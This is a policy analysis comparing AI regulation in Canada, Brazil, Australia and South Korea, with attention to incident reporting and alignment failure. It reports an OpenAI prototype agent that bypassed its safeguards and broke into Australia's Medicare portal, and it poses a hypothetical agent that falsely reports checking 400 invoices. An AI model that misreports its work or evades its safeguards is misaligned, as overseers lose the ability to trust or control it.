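On 25 November, officials at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, discovered a breach of the online system that exporters use to apply for permits, including permits for military goods. Foreign minister Anita Anand announced it on 30 November, the same week the British government gave its account of the attack on its pensions department. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026) attributes the wider intrusion into federal networks to attackers who "appear" to have used AI-enabled tools. On 1 December, Anand said the breach had affected about 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents, according to The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026).

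The government did not need a company to report this harm, because the attackers were in its own network. Officials took five days to go public and six to say how many people were affected. They said much less about AI's role, which is the part that matters for AI law. Neither Anand nor the government's chief information officer explained what pointed to AI, according to *Hackers Got Into Canada's Military Export Permit System* (2026), from the security news digest ThreatRoundup. They did not name a model or a suspect.

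If the attackers used a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have had the best evidence in its records of what they asked the model to do. C-34 would not require the developer to report this evidence. The bill's emergency duties and its questions about police referrals concern death, serious injury and self-harm, and a request for help stealing export documents poses none of these risks. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, a reporting duty would achieve nothing because no developer would have records to hand over.

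Anand promised an investigation and said those affected would be contacted, but her statement proposed no new rule for AI developers. That is defensible on the published facts, because outsiders could not judge AI's part in either this breach or the British attack.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had warned in October that attackers were using AI to link the stages of an attack and repeat it against many targets, while people still chose the targets. If the breach followed that pattern, it would be a case of misuse. But once software carries out several stages by itself, it may also do things its operators did not ask for, and both cases would leave much the same traces in a victim's network. Telling them apart would require the model's own records, which Canada has no general power to demand.

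## Brazil: risk categories set in advance and a child-safety law prompted by a video

Brazil's Congress never made AI law conditional on evidence of harm. Its main AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, lists high-risk uses of AI and would impose legal duties on any company that uses a system in one of those ways. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. In the meantime, the president signed a law to protect children online 42 days after the viral video that prompted it.

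### Two years without a vote

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the AI bill in May 2023. It attracted almost 200 amendments in committee, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024). The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, shows that the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 with four senators against. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

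The work plan of the Chamber of Deputies' special committee, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), called for hearings with panels that balanced opposing views. The committee held 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then had to write a report and a text for deputies to vote on.

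He had not finished his report by 9 June 2026, when the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Motta cited the missing report, other business blocking the agenda, and unfinished talks with the Senate, which would have to consider any changes (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). He did not say that deputies needed more evidence about AI.

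Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported the delay on 16 July, too early for the Hugging Face break-in to have influenced it. Deputies did not visibly move faster after the break-in. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

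Some of the deputies' debate has little to do with danger. Caldero (2026) explains in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that the bill would also make AI developers pay copyright owners. No incident report or model test could settle how much a newspaper should get.

Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from election campaigns in February 2024. It could act without Congress because it writes its own rules for each election. Singapore's Parliament passed a similar ban eight months later. Startupi describes the Brazilian court's requirements for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe.

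### High risk by category

The Senate's text is the latest version either house has approved. Its high-risk list includes AI used in hiring and dismissal, medical diagnosis, border control and the safety systems of water and electricity networks. A company that used AI for one of these purposes would have to test the system, keep records and assess its effects on people's rights. The bill would also ban some uses as an "excessive risk", including social scoring by the state.

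The Brazilian bill reverses the burden of proof in a gap test. In India or Singapore, someone who wants a rule for hiring software has to persuade officials that existing law falls short. Under Brazil's bill, an employer would owe the duties from the start unless it could show that its system fell outside the category. Nobody would first have to show that such software had harmed a Brazilian job applicant.

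The boundaries of each category therefore matter, and senators fought over them. One amendment, published by the Senado Federal, was proposed on the grounds that the list named whole areas of activity and took too little account of how likely and serious the harm was. The amendment would have exempted any system that did not determine the outcome by itself. An employer could then have avoided the duties by having a manager approve every rejection the software proposed.

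Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, rejected a narrower exemption of this kind in his November 2024 report, *Complementação de Voto*. It would have applied to courts whose AI systems work under human supervision. He argued that supervision does not necessarily reduce the risk, because people may trust a system's output too readily. He did narrow the education category to systems that determine students' admission or assess their progress, excluding those that only help with administration.

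The list can also grow. A new network of regulators, which the data protection authority would coordinate, could add uses to it after weighing how likely and how serious the harm would be. The criteria include whether a system:

- could harm people's rights or their access to essential services;
- could cause serious material or moral damage, or discriminate unlawfully;
- would significantly affect vulnerable groups;
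- could do damage that is hard to reverse;
- resembles one that has already caused harm;
- is so opaque that people would struggle to supervise it.

A record of harm is only one of the criteria, and the regulators could add a use without it. For example, they could list AI agents that move money between bank accounts because the losses would be hard to recover. The last criterion could even support a listing on grounds close to alignment failure, since nobody can check the aims of a system that nobody can supervise.

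Gomes also removed the criterion of whether a system operates on a large scale. He reasoned that it would burden too many AI systems, because most are trained on large amounts of data. This seems to confuse the amount of training data with the number of people a system affects. The original bill's criterion concerned the number of people affected, which is sensible for a regulator to consider.

The opposition had another criterion removed, under which regulators had to consider risks to the integrity of information. Gomes dropped it from an earlier draft in a deal to pass the bill, according to Brasil de Fato. Senators also took social media companies' recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list. Even when legislators set risk categories in advance, affected companies and parties can still bargain over what the list includes.

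The network of regulators does not exist yet either. The business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reports that the president has sent Congress a companion bill to create it. Unless Congress passes that bill as well, there may be nobody to use the power to extend the list.

### Incident reports and alignment failure

The bill would require companies to report serious security incidents to the competent authority. These include events that endanger life or physical safety, interrupt critical infrastructure, seriously damage property or the environment, or seriously violate fundamental rights. Companies would have to report within a reasonable time, which regulators would define later.

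The competent authority would often be a sector regulator. Senator Mara Gabrilli wanted companies in regulated sectors to report each incident only once, under their own regulator's rules, and Gomes accepted part of this proposal. A hospital would then presumably report to the health regulator. It is less clear where the maker of a general-purpose model should report, because its product does not belong to any one sector.

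An alignment failure could qualify as a serious incident even if nobody was hurt. If an AI agent running part of the electricity grid cut off a town to meet an efficiency target that its operators had set carelessly, the company would have to report the interruption. Canada's lapsed AIDA, by contrast, counted only harm to individuals. Brazil's reporting duty would also cover some near misses, because a risk to life is enough. But if an engineer stopped an agent just before it deleted a retailer's sales records, the company would probably have nothing to report, because it lost no property and nobody was in danger.

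The larger gap is that the bill does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real conditions. Gomes widened this exemption to make clear that the law is mainly about how people use AI. If an internal test in Brazil led to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the developer could argue that the law did not apply. A regulator might answer that the test took place in real conditions once the models reached the internet. That argument is reasonable, but the senators who wrote the exception were presumably thinking of trials that a company deliberately runs in public.

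Two other provisions deal with behaviour that nobody intended. As Pacheco introduced it, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) includes a principle of preventing systemic risks from unintentional uses and from "unforeseen effects" of AI. This comes close to describing alignment failure, but a principle mainly guides how courts and regulators read the rest of a law and gives developers no specific task. Gomes added a firmer provision, which bans any system that makes it possible to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, whatever its developer intended. The ban was still only part of a bill when Grok's sexualised images caused a scandal in January 2026, so the Brazilian authorities had to rely on existing laws.

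For general-purpose models, the bill uses systemic risk to decide which developers have extra duties. It defines systemic risk as the potential for adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights, and sets no compute threshold. Before releasing such a model, developers would have to describe it, document how they tested for foreseeable risks, and record the risks they could not remove.

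That record might be the most useful part of the bill for catching an alignment failure early, because it could show that a model had deceived its testers or tried to get around its controls. But a regulator would receive it only for models that the developer decided to release. The definition is also a poor fit for loss of control. A lawyer could argue that a model escaping its developer's control threatens everyone's rights, but regulators would probably look first for discrimination and invasions of privacy.

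### The charge of copying Europe

Brasil de Fato reported that the confederation of Brazilian industry, Google and Meta were among those resisting the bill in December 2024. Critics in industry and in Congress say that it copies the European Union's AI Act before anyone has established which harms AI causes in Brazil. If that is right, Brazilian companies would pay for precautions designed for another economy, and regulators would spend time checking uses that may do little damage. Jornal Empresas & Negócios adds that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less predictable.

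The industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais also objects to having no specific legal framework for AI. Its study of the bill begins by saying that this gap creates uncertainty and makes it harder to adopt AI safely (FIEMG, 2025).

Gomes replies that his text moves away from Europe's precautionary approach and relies more on correcting problems after they appear, and that regulators can revise the high-risk list as the technology changes. He also made the preliminary risk assessment a recommended good practice, whereas the earlier draft had required it before a system went on the market.

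This last change is a real concession to the critics. The other differences are smaller than Gomes suggests. The European Act also exempts testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and it lets the European Commission add high-risk uses according to listed criteria. The resemblance helps multinational companies, which can reuse much of the work they do for Europe, more than it helps Brazilian firms that sell only at home.

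Civil society groups answer that AI systems already make decisions about Brazilians, and that waiting for better statistics leaves people without specific rights. Gomes's own report supports them on one point. He kept the restrictions on live facial recognition in public places because such systems make mistakes, particularly with already marginalised groups, though he cited no Brazilian figures.

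The critics are right that Brazil has no record of domestic harm for most of the risk categories on the list. But it will struggle to compile one without a duty to report incidents, which this bill contains. Deputies who doubt the evidence could pass the reporting duty first and settle the categories later. Because both are in the same bill, the dispute over copyright is holding up both.

### The video and the child-safety law

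On 6 August 2025, while the Chamber's committee was still holding hearings on the AI bill, a YouTuber named Felipe Bressanim Pereira, known as Felca, posted a video about the sexualisation of children online. He showed influencers profiting from videos of minors in sexualised situations. He also opened a new social media account to show how quickly the platform's algorithm would fill it with such material. The video drew tens of millions of views within days, and police arrested one of the influencers it featured on 15 August.

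Senator Alessandro Vieira had introduced a bill to protect children online, Bill 2628/2022, almost three years before the video, and the Senate had approved it in November 2024. After the video appeared, Motta, the speaker who would later postpone the vote on AI, promised to put child protection on the agenda. The Chamber passed the bill two weeks after the video's release, the Senate approved the Chamber's changes a week later, and President Lula signed it on 17 September as Law 15.211.

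| | Child-safety bill | AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | October 2022 | May 2023 |
| First approved by the Senate | November 2024 | 10 December 2024 |
| Passed by the Chamber | 20 August 2025 | No known vote by early December 2026 |
| Signed into law | 17 September 2025 | – |

The law covers online services that children are likely to use, and its wording could include chatbots. Platforms must link the accounts of under-16s to a parent or guardian, and can no longer rely on users to state their own age before showing them material unsuitable for minors. They must also remove content that violates children's rights when victims, parents or prosecutors notify them, without waiting for a court order. Fines can reach 50 million reais per violation. The law took effect in March 2026.

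Senators had accepted the case for a law nine months before the video, and child protection groups had been making it for longer, so the video gave Congress little new information. But it made more voters aware of the problem, and deputies would now look worse if they let the bill wait. Felca's experiment probably helped too, because anyone could understand it and repeat it at home.

Recommendation algorithms are AI systems, and platforms presumably did not want theirs to show users sexualised images of children. In that loose sense, Congress legislated after seeing an AI system do something its developer had not intended. Senators had removed this kind of system from the AI bill's high-risk list eight months earlier.

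A video about an AI agent breaking out of a test environment would be less likely to prompt a law. It would not show children, and few viewers could repeat the experiment. Congress also moved quickly in 2025 because both houses broadly agreed on a finished text. Deputies have no agreed text on AI, so even after a shocking incident, Ribeiro might first have to revise his draft.

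## Australia: the mandatory guardrails proposal and the search for gaps in existing law

Australia has changed course twice. In September 2024 its government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI, and in December 2025 it set them aside to rely on existing law. In November 2026, about five months after an OpenAI model broke into a government website, the government announced binding duties for the companies that build the most advanced models.

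### Ten guardrails for high-risk AI

After a consultation, the government concluded in January 2024 that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. That September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten "guardrails" for developers and deployers, the businesses that use AI to provide a product or service. Both would have had to test high-risk systems before release and monitor them afterwards, make sure a person could intervene, keep records and certify that they complied.

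Officials preferred to define high risk by principles, though they asked the public whether a list of uses like the European Union's would be clearer. A company would have considered whether its system could harm:

- people's human rights;
- their physical or mental health or safety;
- their legal position, including their access to services such as housing and finance;
- groups of people, such as First Nations communities;
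- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

The company would then have weighed how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software that decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job would have counted as high risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not have. Principles can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but these would have left each company to make the first judgement about its own product.

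This method does not work for general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. Officials warned that once a harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. They therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, whatever its use. They also asked whether a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or advice from a scientific panel, would better identify the dangerous ones.

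Developers of these models would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model that might develop such capabilities would also have had to disclose the training run to the government. Deployers, however, would have reported incidents to developers. Officials noted that the EU requires some developers to report serious incidents to a regulator but did not propose the same duty.

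### The Productivity Commission's case for waiting

In an August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing all work on the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short, according to the law firm Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), called AI-specific regulation a "last resort".

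The Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Discrimination by an employer is illegal whether or not software is involved, and a rule against it will still apply when the technology changes, whereas a rule specific to AI may leave a loophole for the next technology. The Commission also estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to Australia's output over ten years, and feared that burdensome rules would reduce that gain.

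The Commission had three objections to the guardrails themselves. Officials had designed them without working out what existing laws did. The guardrails might treat common tools such as ChatGPT as high risk just because people can use them for many things. They would also regulate processes, such as testing and record-keeping, when the Commission wanted rules about outcomes.

Casper and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, which they recommend where scientists understand a risk poorly. The Commission's argument is stronger for medical devices, whose makers already face similar requirements and would gain little from a second set. But when a failure has not yet harmed anyone, there is no outcome to regulate, and rules about testing and records may be a government's only option.

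The Commission's evidence on costs comes largely from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. One study it cites found that the regulation halved the number of new apps entering the market. That is a serious concern for laws that bind nearly every business with customers, but it is weak evidence of what duties on a handful of frontier developers would cost.

Several groups worried about the delay. In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, its response to the interim report, the Law Council of Australia supported the reviews but opposed the pause because AI was changing so fast. The Human Technology Institute suggested carrying out the reviews and developing the guardrails at the same time. The Commission replied that rules designed without the reviews could not fit properly with other laws.

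That reply is persuasive for hiring software, which discrimination law already covers in part. It is weaker for developers, because officials had found in 2024 that many laws bind the businesses that use AI but not those that build it. They had also found that many laws assume a human makes the decisions, and that the rules on training models had gaps.

The Commission also cited vehicle design rules, an example that supports its opponents' case. Australia requires each imported vehicle model to meet these national rules because the government judged that general laws could not deal adequately with defects. Australia imports most of its AI too, and a defect in a frontier model would likewise reach many users at once.

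### The gap test, step by step

The Commission set out a procedure for the reviews it wanted, a more detailed version of the test that Singapore's ministry uses. In practice it has four steps:

1. **List the harms.** For each use of AI, officials ask whether it makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI.
2. **Map the existing statutes.** They find the laws that cover each harm, identify who could prevent it, and check whether better guidance or enforcement would be enough.
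3. **Look for what is left over.** A harm may be new or newly common. A law's wording may not clearly apply to AI. AI may make an existing offence much more frequent, or make it hard to prove who is liable.
4. **Choose the least new law.** Officials amend an existing statute if they can, and otherwise write a rule that applies to any technology. They consider an AI-specific rule only if neither would work.

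Fake sexual images easily satisfy all four steps. AI made them cheap to produce, they spread online, and the law needed to cover them more clearly. In 2024 Parliament amended the Criminal Code to ban sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake.

The Commission wanted agencies to review the law in the fields they know. It recommended the Therapeutic Goods Administration's review as a template. That agency, which regulates medicines and medical devices, found existing law "largely appropriate", though many of its findings called for further review. The Treasury found that consumer law might need a clearer definition of "manufacturer" to settle which duties each company in the AI supply chain owes.

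This division of labour leaves out models still in training. They are not yet used for anything, so no agency has a reason to list them.

### An agent that lies about its work

Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler tells an AI agent to check 400 invoices against its delivery records. The agent checks 250, notes in its working file that it will skip the rest, and reports that it has checked all 400. A week later an accountant notices the discrepancy, checks the other 150 by hand, and finds that every invoice is correct.

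This is an alignment failure, because neither the developer nor the wholesaler wanted the agent to deceive anyone. Yet it would be excluded at the first step of the gap test, because nobody has lost money, suffered an injury or had their privacy invaded. An official listing harms could record only that an accountant wasted an afternoon.

The Commission asks about the risk of harm as well as harm itself, so an official could fairly count a case of an agent lying about invoices, because the agent might also lie about safety inspections. But the official would first have to hear about the case, and the wholesaler has no particular reason to tell the government.

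Even then, the official could easily drop the case at the second step. If the software did not do what its seller promised, the wholesaler may have a claim under consumer or contract law, and the official could mark the problem as covered. A refund would not oblige the developer to find out why its model had behaved deceptively or to warn other customers. The official would notice that omission at the third step only if they treated the deception itself as the problem, whether or not it cost anyone money.

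If one of the unchecked invoices had been A$80,000 too high and the wholesaler had paid it, the case would have passed the first step immediately, because there would have been a loss and somebody to sue. The agent's behaviour would have been the same. A government that sorts cases by their outcomes will miss those in which such behaviour happened to cause no loss, even though the risk was the same.

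The 2024 guardrails might have worked somewhat better. Deployers of high-risk AI would have had to report "significant model failures" to the developer, and a false report that work was finished could qualify. But checking invoices is probably not a high-risk use, so whether the duty applied would have depended on how the guardrails for general-purpose models treated businesses that use them. Even if it did apply, the government would not have automatically received the deployer's report.

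### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

On 2 December 2025, eight days before the date of the Commission's final report, the government published its National AI Plan. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* explains that the plan relied on existing law instead of the mandatory guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, promised that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if dealing with bad actors or broader harms required more regulation, but it did not specify how much harm would justify intervention.

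The plan gave much of the work of finding gaps in existing law to the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) had announced about a week earlier. The government set aside A$29.9 million for the institute, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025).

The Institute monitors "upstream" risks, which come from how companies build models and what those models can do, and "downstream" harms to people who use or are affected by them. Regulators tell it about gaps they find in the law, and it advises where legislation might need updating (Pollock, 2025, *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*). It is therefore the natural place to send evidence about a model that doesn't belong to any one sector.

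Australia's AI Safety Institute lists agents that pursue goals autonomously among the systems it monitors. It has contributed to joint international tests of whether agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. It cooperates with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, which suggests that, like Britain's AISI, it depends on their goodwill. The lying invoice agent would fall within its remit, but the institute would learn of the case only if somebody reported it.

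The Institute also started slowly. In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) wrote in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that the Institute was still recruiting staff and that the government had scrapped a proposed advisory body of AI experts.

In April the Australian Government restated the plan in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). Its priorities in July were consumer protection, a digital duty of care, privacy and workplace safety, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026). All four fit an approach built on general laws.

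### The breach of the Medicare portal

The next change came after an incident in June 2026, the month before the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website connected with Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) identifies the website as the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the agent as a prototype model that bypassed its safeguards during training.

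On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia and a new regulator to enforce them. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* both link the announcement to the Medicare breach. Developers of the most technologically advanced models would have six duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

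| | Guardrails of September 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI and general-purpose models | Frontier developers |
| Reporting of failures | Deployers report to developers | Mandatory reporting of AI security breaches |
| Checks | By the developer, a third party or the government | Independent evaluation of models |
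| Regulator | Undecided, with three legal options | A new AI safety regulator |
| Outcome | Set aside in December 2025 | Not yet law in early December 2026 |

The government has in effect returned to the half of its 2024 proposal that covered models whose uses nobody can foresee. Hiring software and other risky uses remain under existing law. This is nearly the opposite of the Productivity Commission's advice, which objected to treating general-purpose models as a special danger.

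The government could still argue that it had followed the gap test. The June breach was a harm, and laws against hacking are hard to apply when no person intended the intrusion. This leaves a gap in liability, which the Commission recognises in its third step and which would be hard to fill with a technology-neutral rule. But officials had identified much of this gap in 2024, and the change since then was that a model had broken into the government's own systems.

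The direct damage may have been modest, since the portal's name suggests it holds statistics rather than patients' files. It mattered more that the model was known to be OpenAI's, which gave ministers an obvious company to regulate. When Britain and Canada announced AI-enabled attacks on their own networks later in November, neither named a model or a suspect, and neither proposed duties for developers in response.

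The Medicare breach was probably one of several causes. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had caused unease worldwide, and that ministers worried about public distrust of AI. The government also presents the duties as a way to build trust and attract investment.

The 2024 proposal would have required developers to disclose some training runs, which might have given Australian officials a reason to ask OpenAI how it was containing its prototype. Disclosure alone would not have stopped the model, and Parliament might not have passed the guardrails by June 2026.

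EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the new law, while Mills expects it in early 2027, with penalties still to be decided. The law's effect will depend on what companies must report. If the duty covers only security breaches, OpenAI would have to report another intrusion like the one in June, but no company would have to report an agent that lied about checking invoices.

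## South Korea and Japan: laws passed before a record of harm

South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 26 December 2024, about 18 months before an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. Japan's parliament passed one in May 2025. Neither waited for a record of harm. But as of early December 2026, neither country could fine a company for breaking its general AI law, because the Korean government had put off fines until at least January 2027 and the Japanese law has no penalties.

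### How South Korea came to legislate

Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* traces the law to a 2021 bill, which ran into difficulties, including uncertainty around the April 2024 general election. By November 2024, members of the new Assembly had introduced 20 AI bills, and a subcommittee merged them into one text. The resulting law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026.

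This history includes no event like the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada or Felca's video in Brazil. Legislators seem to have wanted one framework instead of 20, and wanted it to help Korean companies. The Act's English edition (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026) has 17 articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, says it kept obligations and sanctions to the minimum necessary, according to the news site Digital Today.

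Deepfakes are a partial exception. Korea already had many victims of sexual deepfakes when the Assembly voted, and the ministry defends the Act's labelling rules for AI-generated content as a minimum safeguard against such misuse. No comparable record of harm supports the Act's heavier duties, which apply to a system based on how people use it or how much computing its developer used to train it.

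### Duties that depend on use

South Korea's Act calls a system "high-impact" if it is used in a listed area and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and lending, transport, decisions by public bodies, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add other areas by decree.

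Companies must check for themselves, in advance, whether their system qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm the answer. If it does qualify, they have to:

- run a risk management plan;
- explain the system's results as far as is technically possible, including the main criteria behind them;
- protect users;
- keep the system under human supervision;
- keep documents showing what they did to make it safe.

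The Act only encourages them to assess the effects on people's rights, but public bodies are supposed to favour products that have had this assessment.

Brazil's bill also lists risky uses, but the Korean test adds a judgement about how serious the impact is, and companies have struggled with it. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, of which 212 were about transparency duties such as labelling and 117 were about what counts as high-impact.

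Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out a more basic problem at a seminar in November. The Act applies to companies that "provide" AI or products and services that use it. A bank that builds its own model to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know about the AI can hardly challenge its decisions. According to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang wanted the government to rule this argument out, but did not say that the bank would be right.

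The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. It aims to publish them in January 2027 and expects to do so by mid-2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] "AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Officials still have to decide which lending software the law covers, though Korean legislators did not have to prove that such software had harmed anyone.

### The compute threshold

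The Act's safety duty is meant for the most powerful models, whatever people do with them. The Assembly left the threshold to an enforcement decree, and the government set it at 10^26 operations. Digital Today reports that a system must meet three conditions together:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it poses a risk of affecting people's fundamental rights broadly and seriously.

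A company whose system meets all three criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also monitor for safety incidents, respond to them, and submit the results of this work to the ministry.

Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, a report on a ministry briefing in September 2025, says that South Korea's compute threshold reflects an American national security memorandum and is less strict than the European Union's 10^25. A foreign precedent is not evidence that models become dangerous at that point. The ministry also said at the briefing that no model in the world yet met the standard, so the safety duty did not apply to any existing model, though the ministry expected some to meet it soon.

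South Korea's frontier safety duty was probably not the first in the world, because the European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models were already in force. Korean officials called the Korean duty a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

The duty could still help a government notice an alignment failure. If a developer's tests showed that a model was evading its controls, the developer would presumably have to treat this as a risk and report it to the Korean government. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to such information. But Kang's problem with the word "provide" applies here too, since OpenAI could argue that it had never provided anyone with the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The Act does cover conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it might apply to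 such a model, but only once the model had broken into a Korean company.

### What the threshold catches and misses

Researchers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations and fall below the Korean threshold. With twice as much data, it would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed the threshold.

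In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Korean safety duty does not apply to those models. A few others may exceed the threshold, but less than a year after taking effect it already misses part of the frontier it was meant to cover.

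The other two conditions make this worse, as some invented models show.

| Model | At least 10^26 operations | State of the art | Broad and serious risk | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equally capable model, trained more efficiently with 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outdated model, 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |

The extra conditions exempt the outdated model, which a threshold alone would have burdened needlessly. They don't bring in the efficient model, because they can only remove models from the duty. The European Union's rules, by contrast, allow additions. A model above 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that line.

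Korea may have considered something similar. The draft rules covered systems above 10^26 operations "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. If that description is correct, the government gave up a useful power to designate systems below the threshold when it required systems to meet all the conditions.

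The high-impact list covers some systems that fall below the threshold. A hospital service built on an efficient Claude model, for example, would probably count as high-impact. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a single system can come under both sets of duties. But the list does not include software development or network administration, where an agent may get broad access to other computers.

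### The case for and against counting compute

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before a model exists, which they can't do with a capability test. They have to budget for the chips, so they know roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. Nobody crosses the threshold by accident either, because reaching 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips running for three months, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity. University laboratories and most start-ups can therefore ignore the rule without legal advice.

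Korea has given up much of this advantage, because a developer cannot tell from its chip budget whether a risk to fundamental rights is broad and serious. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations knows that it will meet one condition but can still dispute whether it meets the others.

Developers can also measure compute more easily than anyone else can. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, so an official relying on them might have thought the threshold was working better than it was. The ministry can demand data from a company it suspects of breaking the law, but it would need some reason for suspicion, and a developer below the threshold has no evident duty to report how far below it is.

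*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that compute thresholds are blunt and that the Act burdens firms with paperwork instead of judging how their systems perform. This is a fair complaint about the outdated model, though Casper and colleagues would reply that its maker would only face some unnecessary paperwork. The Kaplan figures suggest the opposite problem, that the threshold regulates too little.

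That error grows over time. If developers halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. Its developer would then have no obligations for building a system that was regulated two years earlier. The decree counts cumulative training compute, which should include later refinement but excludes the extra computing a model does in use.

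The government could lower the threshold without going back to the Assembly, because it is set in the decree. It has already shown that it can revise the decree quickly. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes amendments proposed in May for July 2026, including a wider definition of groups with poor access to AI. It is harder to say how far to lower the threshold, because Kaplan did not publish how far below 10^26 the Claude models were. Matching the European figure would cover more of them, but also more models that pose little danger. It would be better to keep a number as the default and let officials add models with worrying results in capability tests.

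### A grace period and small fines

The Act allows fines of up to 30 million won, about US$21,000. Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if their annual sales exceed 1 trillion won, and the maximum fine is 0.003% of that amount. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, companies can be fined for disobeying a corrective order, failing to give the required notices about AI, or failing to appoint a representative. A frontier developer that neglected its safety duty would therefore seem to risk a fine only if the ministry ordered it to comply and it refused.

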